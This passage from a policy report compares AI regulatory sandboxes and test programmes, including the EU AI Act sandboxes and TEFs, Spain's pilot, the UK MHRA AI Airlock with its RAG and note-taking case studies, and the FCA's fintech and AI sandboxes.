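These rights limit authorities' discretion but leave much of it intact, because the criteria are broad and the recitals give them no weights. An authority could reject almost any project on the ground that the authority would learn too little from it. A court can easily check whether the authority gave reasons and heard the applicant, but will find it much harder to decide whether one project is more innovative than another.

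The emphasis on learning also disadvantages companies with ordinary problems. An authority that has already supervised three mole-checking products may have little to learn from a fourth, even if the fourth company needs more help than the others did. Priority for SMEs would not help, because it applies only to companies that meet the selection criteria. Turning the fourth company away would be fair enough if it could read what the first three had learned. But under the Act, an authority can publish an exit report only with the agreement of the company concerned, and a company that spent staff time learning those lessons may not want to share them with a competitor.

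The duty to keep up with demand has a similar weakness. The implementing regulation lets authorities consider their resources when deciding how many applicants to accept. An authority with five qualified people cannot supervise 50 projects properly, so the number of places will depend mostly on what each government is willing to spend.

### Four networks of test sites

Officials can tell the mole company what evidence it needs, but they may not have a laboratory in which to produce it. The EU therefore also funds Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs), which the European Commission describes as large reference sites, physical and virtual, where companies can test AI software and robots with technical support. There are four, each covering one part of the economy:

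| Facility | What companies can test there |
|---|---|
| agrifoodTEF | AI and robots for farming and food |
| TEF-Health | AI and robots for healthcare, including their clinical validity and safety |
| AI-MATTERS | AI for factories and industrial robots |
| CitCom.ai | AI for cities, including energy and transport |

The Commission and the member states share the cost of the TEFs. Each facility has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, and together they have more than €220 million over five years. The facilities accept products at "technology readiness levels" 6 to 8, which run roughly from a prototype that works in a realistic setting to a finished system.

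The TEFs are open to technology providers from across Europe. A company does not have to raise an interesting legal question to use one, so the fourth company to develop mole-checking software has a better chance of getting into a TEF than into a sandbox. TEF-Health could help it validate the software and assess its safety.

Price could still keep small companies out, and EU law treats the two kinds of help differently. Under the implementing regulation, advice and supervision by an authority are typically non-economic, because they are an exercise of public power. Economic services come under the EU's State aid rules, which restrict subsidies to companies. Laboratory testing that a private firm could sell might well count as economic. The mole company might therefore get free legal advice but have to pay for its tests.

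The Commission's overview of the TEFs, updated in September 2026, lists neither prices nor the number of companies that have used them. A budget shows how much governments have contributed, but to judge whether the money was well spent, outsiders would also need to know how many products each facility had tested, how many came from small companies, what those companies paid and how often the tests found a serious fault.

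A TEF test does not by itself protect a company from fines, because a TEF is not a regulator. Sandboxes and TEFs work better together. Under Article 58, authorities must direct companies, especially small ones, to the TEFs where relevant. A TEF can also host tests that an authority supervises, so each country would not have to pay for its own test farm or model factory.

Like the Singapore testers, the TEFs have a mixed role. The Commission wants them to help bring trustworthy AI to market and encourage its use, and they help integrate a product into its surroundings as well as validate it. Staff who have helped a company get its robot working may be slow to conclude that it is unsafe. A notified body that took no part in that work is a useful check on them.

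### What changed in 2026

The Act originally gave countries until 2 August 2026 to open a sandbox, but a year earlier most were not close to ready. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing by Marcelin for the European Parliament's research service, cites an August 2025 count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern. Only Spain had a sandbox running. Five countries were setting one up, four had announced that they would, and 16 had not communicated any plans. These figures add up to 26, although the EU has 27 members.

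These counts depend on how a sandbox is defined. The Future of Life Institute had described Denmark's as operational three months before Ahern's count. Spain's was a pilot and has since closed, in June 2026.

The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The extra year was hard to avoid, because the Commission adopted its implementing regulation three months after the original deadline. Countries that met the original deadline would have had to hire staff, write admission rules and accept applicants before they knew what EU law required.

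The Omnibus also postponed the rules that sandboxes are meant to help companies follow. According to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as biometrics and education now take effect in December 2027, and those for AI in products such as lifts and toys in August 2028. They had been due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027 respectively.

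Even so, the new dates leave little time. A sandbox that opens on the last permitted day will have until early November 2027 to answer its first applicants. If accepted at that point, a company with a biometric system would have about one month in the sandbox before the rules applied to it, and a toy maker would have about nine months. By comparison, Spain's pilot lasted 14 months. Companies that want to finish before the rules take effect need a country that opens its sandbox early. The Commission encourages countries to run pilots before formally choosing their authorities.

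Protection from fines under the high-risk rules is worth very little until those rules apply, so early sandbox participants will join mainly for the advice.

The Omnibus also made real-world testing easier. Previously, companies could run these tests outside a sandbox only for uses of AI that the Act lists, such as recruitment. They can now also test AI in products such as medical devices. Countries may allow such tests for AI in vehicles and aircraft, which have their own safety laws, if they first adopt a framework and notify the Commission. A company that combines a real-world test with a sandbox can cover both in one plan.

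### A sandbox run by the Commission

The Omnibus allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act, to open a sandbox for the whole EU. The original proposal provided for this from 2028, according to the law firm CMS. The adopted law sets no date and does not require the AI Office to open a sandbox.

The EU sandbox would give priority to SMEs and to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of an SME. The Decoder reports upper limits of 750 employees and €150 million in revenue. A company that hires its 250th employee would therefore keep its priority in the EU sandbox, though it could lose it in a national one.

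But few companies of that size could use it. The EU sandbox would cover only systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. A start-up that builds a product on somebody else's model, as most do, would normally have to use a national sandbox. The companies most likely to qualify are large model developers and platforms, so the priority could have little effect.

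### Spain's pilot

Spain started planning its sandbox before the Act was final. According to esmartcity.es (2023), private organisations and public bodies could apply with systems that were already on sale or still in testing. The EU's current rules, by contrast, exclude systems already on sale unless they have changed substantially.

Spain's digital ministry took applications from 23 December 2024 to 23 January 2025 and held an information day on 9 January, two weeks before the deadline (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2024). The pilot attracted 44 applications, including 18 from SMEs, six from start-ups and one from a French company, according to El Derecho's *España concluye con éxito el primer 'sandbox' de inteligencia artificial de Europa*. In April 2025 the ministry provisionally chose 12 of the 44, and 11 completed the pilot.

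The work had three stages. Participants first received training and advice on their legal duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally checked whether the systems complied. A panel of independent experts advised them. The systems came from areas including medical products, biometrics, recruitment, machinery and critical infrastructure.

According to Infobae, two of the 11 systems came from large companies (Airbus Operations and Adevinta Jobs), four from small or medium-sized companies, four from start-ups, and one from a research foundation from Galicia. Small companies and start-ups thus made up about 73% of those that finished, compared with about 55% of applicants. This suggests that they were not at a disadvantage, although some participants had technical support from companies such as Google Cloud and the bank BBVA, which many small firms would not have.

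The pilot cost about €4.3 million, or roughly €390,000 for each system that finished. At that average, accepting all 44 applications would have cost about €17 million. The true figure would probably be lower, because some of the money paid for work the ministry had to do only once, such as writing guides. Still, the cost helps explain why an authority might struggle to keep up with demand. If a large company had to pay several hundred thousand euros for its own supervision, it might prefer to hire consultants, who cannot suspend its project.

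The ministry published its report in October 2026. According to Infobae, the main finding was that companies have more trouble turning the law into internal procedures and effective controls than understanding it. They found risk management, data governance, human oversight and monitoring a product after its sale especially demanding, among other areas. The work required depended more on the system's complexity and maturity than on the organisation's size.

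That last finding supports free entry for small companies. If a start-up has to do as much work as Airbus to make a similar system comply, the work will occupy a far larger share of its staff. But the evidence is limited, because 11 systems from so many industries allow only rough comparisons.

If the chief difficulty is practical, as the main finding suggests, many companies may need templates and worked examples more than the regulator's opinion that a sandbox offers. Spain's Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025) also produced material of this kind as part of the project: two introductory guides, 13 technical ones and a set of checklists. The guides may prove to be the pilot's most valuable result. The participants' experience helped to improve them, and the 32 applicants that did not get in can now use them too.

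The report also concluded that sandboxes are a very effective way to reduce uncertainty about AI regulation, but the ministry was judging a project it had run itself, so this conclusion deserves some caution. At the closing event, officials gave diplomas to the 11 systems, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Infobae's account of the report does not mention how many met all the Act's requirements. Studies suggest that sandboxes in finance help companies attract investment, but nobody has yet shown the same for AI. Spain could start by comparing the 11 that finished with the 32 it turned away, to see which bring compliant products to market sooner.

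Spain's next sandboxes may be less independent of the officials who enforce the Act. The ministry that ran the pilot had no enforcement role, and Spain has a separate agency, AESIA, to supervise AI. Under a bill approved by the government in May 2026, only authorities that police products on the market or appoint notified bodies could set up further sandboxes. Their advice would be more authoritative because it would come directly from the people who enforce the law, but the same officials might later have to act against a product they had helped to shape. The bill would also require authorities responsible for fundamental rights to take part, giving them a chance to object from a different perspective.

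### Doubts about staff, coordination and appeal

Critics were already pointing to practical problems with the EU's plan in 2025. Each country has to find people who understand both machine learning and product law, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Marcelin warns that some authorities will get more resources than others, so similar companies may receive very different help depending on where they apply.

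The Act lets countries set up a joint sandbox, as long as each gets an equivalent level of coverage. Two small countries could jointly fund a team that neither could afford alone. The Commission may also supply technical support, advice and tools. The EU-funded project EUSAiR has been developing common methods for sandboxes. More than 150 European Digital Innovation Hubs, regional centres that advise companies on technology, can help applicants prepare. These measures should reduce duplicated work, but none of them funds permanent staff in national authorities.

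Coordination is difficult within a country too. The mole company needs guidance on AI, data protection and medical devices, possibly from three separate authorities. If they disagree, it may wait months for an answer they all accept. The Omnibus requires authorities to involve the data protection regulator whenever a project uses personal data, along with any other regulators whose laws apply. This reduces the risk that one regulator will approve something another later forbids, but projects may have to wait for the slowest authority.

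A sandbox also has to attract companies. Marcelin cites work by Claudio Novelli and colleagues, who argue that its designers must balance attracting innovators against ensuring that they comply. An early prototype, for example, needs different support from a nearly finished product, so a single fixed programme would suit neither well. Marcelin also cites a World Bank warning, based on financial sandboxes, that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

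Whether a company should enter a sandbox depends on what it can get elsewhere. It can read Spain's guides for free, pay a consultant, or run a real-world test outside a sandbox. In a sandbox, it must show its faults to officials who can stop the project, and it gets no certificate at the end. Sandboxes are most valuable to companies that have an unusual legal question the guides do not answer or that need to reuse sensitive data. That may be a fairly small group, which would reduce competition for places.

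### Competition between countries

Marcelin is also concerned that AI companies might choose the least strict sandbox. The French company's application to Spain's pilot shows that companies will apply to sandboxes abroad, although there is no sign that it wanted leniency. Governments also have a reason to be lenient, since many want AI companies to settle in their country and a reputation for quick, friendly supervision might attract them.

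Article 58 makes leniency more tempting by requiring that participation in any national sandbox have the same legal effects throughout the EU. Without this rule, a company might have to go through a sandbox in every country where it wanted to sell, which would defeat the purpose of a single market. But if those legal effects include protection from fines, a company that followed lax guidance in one country could escape a fine for harm to people's rights in another.

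The implementing regulation requires authorities to use common selection criteria. They should also use common templates, which they may adjust only where strictly necessary. An authority that suspends a project must promptly inform the AI Office and explain why. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, are to evaluate the sandboxes, possibly with an independent evaluator.

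The most important safeguard may be that an exit report carries limited weight. A notified body in Germany can still reject a product that has a favourable report from a lenient country, and people the product harms can still sue. These checks are weaker for the many high-risk systems, including most of those used in recruitment and education, that need only the company's own conformity assessment. With no notified body involved, a favourable exit report might go unexamined until something went wrong.

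The limited weight of exit reports also creates a dilemma for the EU. Giving them more weight would make entering a sandbox worth the effort for more companies, but a lenient country could then do more damage.

On 4 December 2026 member states agreed on common principles for all regulatory sandboxes, not only those for AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*. Their recommendation encourages cross-border sandboxes and calls for procedures to stop experiments that could cause harm. It also accepts that sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from legal requirements, which goes further than the AI Act's protection from fines. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, interprets the Commission's September proposal for the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The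 recommendation is not binding, so it cannot prevent a country from using exemptions to attract companies.

Nobody can yet tell whether countries will compete in this way, because only one pilot has finished and there is nothing to compare it with. Once several sandboxes have produced exit reports, the AI Board could compare how often products from each one later fail a conformity assessment or harm someone. It could look first at any country whose sandbox never suspends a project, even though its products often fail after leaving it.

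## The UK medicines regulator's test programme for medical AI

A company that sells AI for diagnosing or treating patients in Britain must follow the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which also cover scanners and hip implants. These rules are harder to apply to software that changes with every update, or that words its answers differently each time, than to products that stay the same after they go on sale. Since spring 2024, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces the rules, has run a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock to find out how companies can prove that such software is safe.

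The MHRA may later have to act against a product it has advised on, whereas the ministry that ran Spain's pilot had no enforcement role. The MHRA does not certify devices itself. Makers of the lowest-risk devices (Class I) declare that their own products comply. Makers of riskier devices generally need a certificate from an approved body, the British counterpart of the EU's notified bodies.

### Getting in

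Applicants to the pilot had to be developing AI that would count as a medical device, hold the right to market it in the UK and commit to working with the MHRA throughout the tests. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), reviewers then looked for innovative products that could benefit patients, raised a regulatory problem and were ready for trial. Companies also had to bring their own data and testing environment, unless they were only joining a workshop.

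About 40 applicants applied to the first phase during the two weeks allowed. The MHRA shortlisted nine and chose five. Four finished, and the fifth became insolvent. The second phase, from April 2025 to spring 2026, attracted 51 applications for seven places, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). The MHRA accepted about one applicant in eight in the first phase and one in seven in the second, while Spain's pilot accepted more than one in four.

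According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot call for applications*, the regulator would choose a "portfolio" of products that taught it as much as possible, so meeting the criteria did not guarantee a place. Applicants to the pilot most often wanted to know whether their product counted as a medical device. The MHRA left that question for the second phase, partly because other bodies were studying it. A company with a common problem could therefore miss out because it applied in the wrong year. The third phase opened for applications in October 2026 and concentrates on monitoring products after they go on sale, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* web page.

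Around three-quarters of applicants in both phases were small firms, but the MHRA reserves no places for them. It has also accepted Philips, a multinational, and NHS England, a public body. University of Nottingham researchers who independently evaluated the pilot found that people regarded the selection as fair, but all the companies they interviewed had been accepted.

The health department is paying £1.2 million a year for the programme from 2026 to 2029, according to Health Tech World's *MHRA expands AI Airlock programme with a £3.6 million funding boost* (2026). If the MHRA again takes seven products a year, that is about £170,000 each, roughly half what Spain spent. The Airlock can be cheaper because the companies do most of the testing.

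### Three kinds of test

The simplest test is a workshop, which the MHRA calls a simulation. Officials, doctors, approved bodies, patient representatives and technical experts discuss how the rules would apply to a product in various situations. In a virtual test, the company runs its product on real or artificial data away from patients. In a real-world test, the product processes data from real care, but nobody uses its output to treat patients.

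Three of the seven products in the second phase went through virtual and real-world tests. The other four had only the workshop, so a company can truthfully say it took part in the Airlock even if experts discussed its product but did not run it.

A committee of outside experts advises on the projects. Its members come from approved bodies, the health service, the data protection regulator and NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England. The MHRA helps each company frame its question and choose a method, but the companies run the virtual and real-world tests and analyse the results themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). In the pilot, MHRA staff did not see the test datasets or the products' technical files. The agency considered this appropriate because it was looking for gaps in the rules, not checking whether products complied.

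Participants therefore cannot present a place in the Airlock as proof of safety. When the MHRA announced the pilot's participants, it said that selection "does not constitute a regulatory approval". Its reports also mention no protection from fines like the EU's. Even so, participants told the Nottingham researchers that they had gained publicity and legitimacy, which could help them with customers who do not know how little the MHRA checked.

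### SmartGuideline and invented answers

SmartGuideline, made by AutoMedica, answers doctors' questions about treatment. Like other products built on language models, it can produce "hallucinations", plausible statements that are false or have no basis in the source. British law requires a device's benefits to outweigh its foreseeable risks, and AutoMedica wanted to show that it could control the risk of hallucinations through the product's design.

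SmartGuideline used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software first finds relevant passages in a store of NICE guidelines and official drug information, and the model then writes its answer from them. To test this, AutoMedica gave doctors questions based on the same material. The doctors answered them with either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o, without knowing which. Reviewers then counted hallucinations and omissions (cases where the system failed to answer).

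| Version tested | System | Answers | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| Early | ChatGPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Later | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Later | ChatGPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The early version's strict safety rules stopped it from answering many questions with unfamiliar wording. The later version did much better, but wording still affected its answers. It answered a question about "signs that indicate need for referral" for leg ulcers but failed on one about "referral criteria".

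The absence of hallucinations is impressive but, as in Singapore's pilot, a few hundred tests can miss a rare fault. A system that hallucinated in 0.7% of its answers, or 70 in every 10,000, would still have about a 5% chance of producing no hallucinations in 436 answers.

The comparison also favoured SmartGuideline, which is designed to stick to the source material. Twelve of ChatGPT's 23 hallucinations involved information that was correct but did not match that material. The case study also treats omissions as carrying no clinical risk, because they give the doctor nothing to act on. That is debatable, since a doctor in a hurry who gets no answer may rely on a faulty memory.

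AutoMedica also asked the system each of 1,000 questions ten times. On one measure, the repeated answers were 97% similar in meaning. This is encouraging, but answers that score as very similar can still give different doses.

The MHRA's pilot report recommends that guidance encourage RAG, along with checks for new errors such as omissions. The checks are important because RAG does not eliminate errors. OncoFlow, another pilot product, used RAG to match cancer patients to treatment guidelines and still had a hallucination rate of 3.4%.

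### TORTUS and notes that go too far

TORTUS transcribes a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Its maker, Tortus AI, sells it as a Class I device, so no approved body checks it. But an invented sentence in a note can affect diagnosis and treatment, and software meant to inform either can belong to a higher class. The company wanted to know how to detect when a note-taking tool had begun to influence medical decisions, and at what point this should change its class.

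It tested two safeguards, switching each on and off. The Shell compares the draft note with the transcript and with anything the doctor has typed in, then removes or rewrites unsupported statements. The Context Guardrail screens the doctor's typed text for instructions outside the product's purpose, such as a request for a treatment plan.

The company first used simulated consultations, mostly from public datasets, and added typed text designed to push the system off course. It then ran the same comparison on real consultations in a hidden copy of the system, without storing patients' data or changing the notes doctors received. Software split each note into short pieces and picked out those the transcript did not support. A language model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each unsupported piece could affect a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision. In one simulated case, the note recorded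 that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, which could lead a doctor to overlook a lung disease.

The table gives the share of notes with at least one such piece:

| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell worked in both simulations and real consultations. The Context Guardrail helped in the simulations but had no statistically significant effect on real consultations, probably because real doctors rarely try to manipulate the system. A company that had tested only with artificial attacks would have overestimated the guardrail's everyday value.

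One note in five is still a lot, given that the transcript or typed text supported 98.9% of the pieces in real notes with both safeguards on. The two figures are compatible because a note has many pieces. If a note has 20, and each has a 1.1% chance of being unsupported, the chance of at least one unsupported piece is:

1 − 0.989²⁰ ≈ 0.20

These figures depend partly on GPT-5.2's judgement. Based on tests of an NHS England tool that summarises patient records, the MHRA's second programme report concludes that a language model's judgement is not enough on its own.

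Tortus AI did not find a level of drift at which a product should move to a higher class. The case study report distinguishes accidental errors, which the maker should control as safety risks, from functions the maker deliberately adds to guide clinical decisions, which may call for a higher class. The distinction is workable in law, but an invented diagnosis can do the same harm whether or not anyone intended it.

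TORTUS also relies on doctors to check every note, and a pilot project suggests that such checks may weaken. Newton's Tree, a company that monitors hospital AI, found that readers in Glasgow agreed with chest X-ray software more often over time, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly steady. The Glasgow readers were all trainees, and some of their sessions were at night. Most of the Leeds readers had over ten years' experience and worked normal hours. These were interim results from 180 reports, and one reader could have caused the trend. The trainees may also have agreed more because they were learning from software that was right.

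### What has changed in the rules

The pilot produced 40 recommendations and the second phase 31, many of them for new guidance. The clearest legal development concerns predetermined change control plans, in which an approved body agrees in advance to certain future updates and the tests they must pass, so the maker does not need a new assessment each time. British law did not provide for these plans during the second phase, but draft regulations that would allow them appeared in 2026 while the MHRA was writing its report. The draft covers only products that approved bodies assess, which excludes Class I devices such as TORTUS.

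Only part of the credit for the draft belongs to the Airlock, because the MHRA had already published principles for these plans and regulators in other countries were also interested in them.

The MHRA has been slower to produce guidance. In October 2026 it still listed better guidance on its web page as something the programme was working towards, and stated that the Airlock's reports are not formal guidance. Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated the second phase, found that participants most consistently asked for clearer guidance. Participants also found the six-month schedule tight, and the Airlock's technical experts thought testing should take six to 12 months.

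### Advising and enforcing

The MHRA has some safeguards against being lenient towards products it has advised on. Approved bodies, not the MHRA, issue the certificates, and a separate Airlock team works with the companies. In the pilot, members of the governing board and the expert committee had to declare their interests. One person told the Nottingham researchers that the committee and the Airlock team acted as a "firewall" that kept that person's organisation independent of the companies.

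This separation is incomplete. Approved bodies sit on the expert committee and attend the workshops, so they help shape evidence that they may later have to judge. No approved body is involved for Class I devices, so the MHRA is the main outside check on products such as TORTUS. Neither programme report describes a rule to keep Airlock staff out of later enforcement decisions about the companies they advised.

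The selection of NHS England raises a similar problem. NHS England has a representative on the board that approved the second group of participants, which included its summarising tool. The report does not mention whether the representative withdrew from the decision.

The MHRA's distance from the tests means that it has not endorsed results it might later have to disown, but also that it bases some of its recommendations on data it has not checked, from companies with an interest in the outcome. AutoMedica sells a product that uses RAG, and the MHRA now wants to encourage RAG. Tortus AI concluded that a safeguard like the Shell should be considered for all note-taking systems. Both ideas are sensible, but they would also benefit these companies.

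Rivals can at least examine that evidence, because the MHRA has published the test designs and many of the results, including the unflattering figure of 39% for TORTUS without its safeguards. Singapore's scheme keeps such scores private, and an EU authority needs the company's consent to publish an exit report. The MHRA's workshop reports, such as the *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, also include suggestions for manufacturers in general. A company the MHRA turned away can copy a method from these documents, but it cannot ask officials whether the method would suit its product.

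### Private laboratories in the United States

In the United States, the Coalition for Health AI backed a plan to have private laboratories test medical AI. Its members include large hospital systems and technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. Two federal health officials helped write the plan, which appeared in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. Under the plan, a national network of "assurance laboratories" would check AI products and monitor how well they worked in use. Large hospital systems were obvious candidates to run the laboratories because they hold the patient records needed for testing.

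But some of these hospital systems also develop AI or invest in it. Smaller companies feared that they would have to reveal their trade secrets to a competitor and pay it to examine their products. In 2024 a group of House Republicans, including Jay Obernolte, complained to health officials about the conflict of interest and warned that established companies could use the laboratories to hold back rivals.

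In October of that year, the coalition responded with draft certification rules that would require laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers and protect developers' intellectual property. A start-up would then know if the laboratory testing its product was also a competitor, but disclosure alone would not provide another laboratory to do the testing.

The Biden administration left office without making the network part of federal regulation. In 2025 the Trump administration's deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, publicly distanced the government from the coalition.

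The MHRA does not sell AI, so a company in the Airlock does not have to reveal its secrets to a competitor. But the Airlock completed work on only 11 products in its first two phases. A network of laboratories could have tested many more and used patient records that the developers had never seen.

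## The UK financial regulator's sandbox and live testing

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which authorises and supervises British financial firms, opened its sandbox in 2016 and had accepted more than 200 applications by March 2026. Spain's pilot and the MHRA's Airlock each accepted 12 products, too few to measure how a place affects a company. Economists have studied the FCA sandbox's early participants, and their work is the best evidence so far on how official selection affects a firm. Much less is known about the two schemes for AI that the FCA added in 2025.

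### How the original sandbox works

A firm normally needs the FCA's authorisation to sell a financial service. In the sandbox, it gets a restricted authorisation and tries its product on a limited number of customers, usually for six months. A case officer helps it plan the test and work out which rules apply. Afterwards the firm reports its results and often applies for full authorisation. The main entry criteria, according to *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), are that the product is a genuine innovation that benefits British consumers, and that the firm has a developed test plan and needs the FCA's help.

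Getting in has become harder. The FCA accepted 24 of 69 applications for the first group in 2016 but only 14 of 142 in the year to March 2026, according to its *Reference Case Number* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request. Some of the 142 may still have been awaiting a decision. Applications had nearly tripled in a year while the number of places stayed about the same. According to the FCA's *Theme 4*, 59% of the applicants turned away from its innovation services did not show a need for support and 58% were not genuinely innovative, with some failing on both counts. These were the most common reasons for rejection.

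### What admission did for fundraising

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) reviewed the sandbox's first year. According to CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation*, 40% of participants had secured funding during or after their tests. This figure is weak evidence by itself that the sandbox helped firms raise money, because some would have done so anyway.

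Cornelli and colleagues tried to measure the effect of admission to the sandbox. By mid-2019 the FCA had admitted 118 firms in five groups. The researchers found 106 of them in PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals. They left out large companies and firms with incomplete records, which reduced the main sample to 56.

Comparing these firms with outsiders could mislead, since the FCA chooses promising firms. The researchers therefore compared firms that it admitted at different times. Suppose firm A entered in June 2017 and firm B in July 2018. For a year, A was in and B was not, although the FCA eventually chose both. If A's fundraising rose more than B's during that year, the difference is an estimate of the effect of admission. For all the firms together, the calculation is roughly:

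log(1 + capital raised) = firm's usual level + general level that quarter + β × admitted

"Admitted" is 0 before a firm enters the sandbox and 1 afterwards, so β measures the effect of admission. The other two terms control for lasting differences between firms and for booms and slumps that affect all of them.

The estimate for β was 0.148, which Cornelli and colleagues report as a 15% increase in capital raised, or about $700,000 on an average deal of $4.7 million. A firm's chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average chance of 6.1%. The researchers got almost the same results when they compared 54 of the firms with 158 similar firms that never entered the sandbox.

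The two headline figures do not fit together well. At a 6.1% chance, 1,000 firms would make 61 deals in a quarter, worth about $287 million at the average deal size. At 9.2%, they would make 92 deals, worth about $432 million, which is 51% more rather than the headline 15%. Deals might have become smaller, but the logarithm is a likelier explanation. In most quarters a firm raised nothing, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every amount. As a result, the size of the jump when a firm goes from raising nothing to raising something depends on whether they count in dollars or in millions of dollars. The change in the chance of raising money does not have this problem, so it is the more reliable result, but it rests on only about 55 quarters in which a firm raised money (6.1% of the sample's 908 quarterly records).

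### What the comparison can rule out

A general boom in financial technology cannot explain the result, because it would also have helped firms that were still waiting to enter. Lasting differences in quality between the firms cannot explain it either. Cornelli and colleagues also found that the same investor, in the same quarter, was more likely to fund a firm that had entered the sandbox than one that had not, so a tax break or a sudden increase in investors' funds is unlikely to be the cause.

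But firms choose when to apply. A firm that plans to seek investors next spring may apply to the sandbox this autumn, and might have raised the money without it. The researchers saw no rise in fundraising before entry, which is reassuring, but the data would not show a firm's plan to raise money until the money arrived.

The comparison also measures the combined effect of everything that comes with admission. The FCA's selection may be an accurate sign of a firm's quality. The case officer's advice and the restricted authorisation may make the firm a safer investment. Or investors may simply be impressed by official approval.

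The timing suggests that being selected mattered in itself. Most of the increase came in the first two quarters after entry, when many firms were still running their tests, so investors were probably not waiting to learn whether the product worked. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that admission acts as a certificate of quality. Younger and smaller firms gained more, and firms attracted more first-time investors and more American ones. These investors know the least about British start-ups, so they have the most to learn from the FCA's judgement, but they would also be the most easily swayed if admission were no guide to quality.

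There is some evidence that the advice helped too. Firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in law or finance, and these firms presumably needed a case officer less. But they might also have gained less because investors worried less about them from the start.

Admission to the sandbox is informative about a firm's quality only if the FCA picks better firms. The published version of the study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), reports that sandbox firms were more likely to survive than comparable firms and patented more. Good selection would produce these results. However, extra funding also helps firms survive and pay for patents, so admission could have had the same effect even if the FCA had not picked better firms.

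By contrast, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found no evidence that firms did better after entering the same sandbox than before. The study matched 38 participants with 38 similar start-ups to compare fundraising, and 46 with 46 to compare company accounts. Participants did better than the start-ups outside the sandbox, so on this evidence the FCA is fairly good at spotting strong firms but adds little to them. The samples are so small that the study could have missed a real gain, so it weakens the case for a funding effect but does not disprove it.

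The FCA could help settle the question by choosing at random from the applicants that met its criteria and publishing the names of all that qualified. Firms that were selected and firms that were not would then have the same official recognition, so any later difference between the two groups would come from taking part. At about 14 places a year, the experiment would take several years.

### The Supercharged Sandbox

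The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, which began in September 2025, is for firms that are still experimenting with AI. They work in a secure cloud environment without real customers. Nvidia supplies computing power and AI software, and NayaOne supplies the platform. Firms also get datasets, expert advice and a chance to present their work at the end.

According to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox*, officials assess whether a project is relevant to British finance, innovative and feasible, and what good it might do. AI must play a substantial part in the project, and the firm must need the sandbox itself, not just general support. For the first group, which ran until January 2026, the FCA chose 22 of 132 applicants (23 according to its performance figures). For the second, which runs from July to December 2026, it chose 21 of 199. The second group includes the pension company Scottish Widows, the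 payments firm TrueLayer and the charity Money Advice Trust. Its projects include AI agents that make payments, fraud detection, and services for vulnerable customers.

The FCA has described these subjects, held a showcase for the first group in January 2026 and scheduled one for the second in late November. Its accounts omit error rates and the number of products that have reached customers. NayaOne's *Inside the FCA’s Supercharged Sandbox Showcase* (2026) favourably describes the first showcase, where 20 enterprises presented their systems, but NayaOne is a supplier and has an interest in the programme's success.

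### Testing on invented customers

Banks cannot freely share customer records with start-ups, so the Supercharged Sandbox offers synthetic data, which imitate real records without describing real people. The FCA does not explain on the programme's page how it makes the data.

One common method is simulation. A programmer invents customers and gives them rules to follow, such as receiving a salary on the 25th, paying rent on the 1st and shopping at weekends. The programmer also invents fraudsters, who might make two small payments to a new account before a large one. The simulation then generates millions of transactions, each correctly labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Real data often lack correct labels because some fraud goes unnoticed.

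Another method trains a statistical model on real records. The model learns relationships, such as how spending varies with age and income, and generates new records with similar patterns. These are usually more realistic, but a model that fits the original records too closely may reproduce details of a real person. If developers blur the data to prevent this, they tend to lose records resembling unusual customers first.

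A system can do well on either kind of data and still fail in use. Suppose it catches 95% of simulated fraud, but a fifth of real fraud uses a trick that the programmer did not think of, and the system catches only 10% of that. Its real detection rate is:

(0.8 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 0.10) = 0.78

The system may also raise more false alarms. If no simulated customer receives wages in cash or supports relatives abroad, the system may flag real people who do as suspicious. Hiding the synthetic data from the developer, as NIST does with its test photographs, would not fix this, because the hidden records would have the same gaps.

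Real people also react to a system. Fraudsters change tactics once it blocks them, and customers misunderstand advice or leave out an embarrassing debt. When the FCA consulted firms and other organisations about live testing, they asked whether a model that works in the laboratory still works with real customers, according to the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025). They also described "data drift", in which the data a model receives gradually becomes less like the data it was trained on.

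Synthetic data are still useful for finding faults cheaply before a system harms anyone, because a system that fails on simple invented customers is unlikely to cope with real ones.

### AI Live Testing

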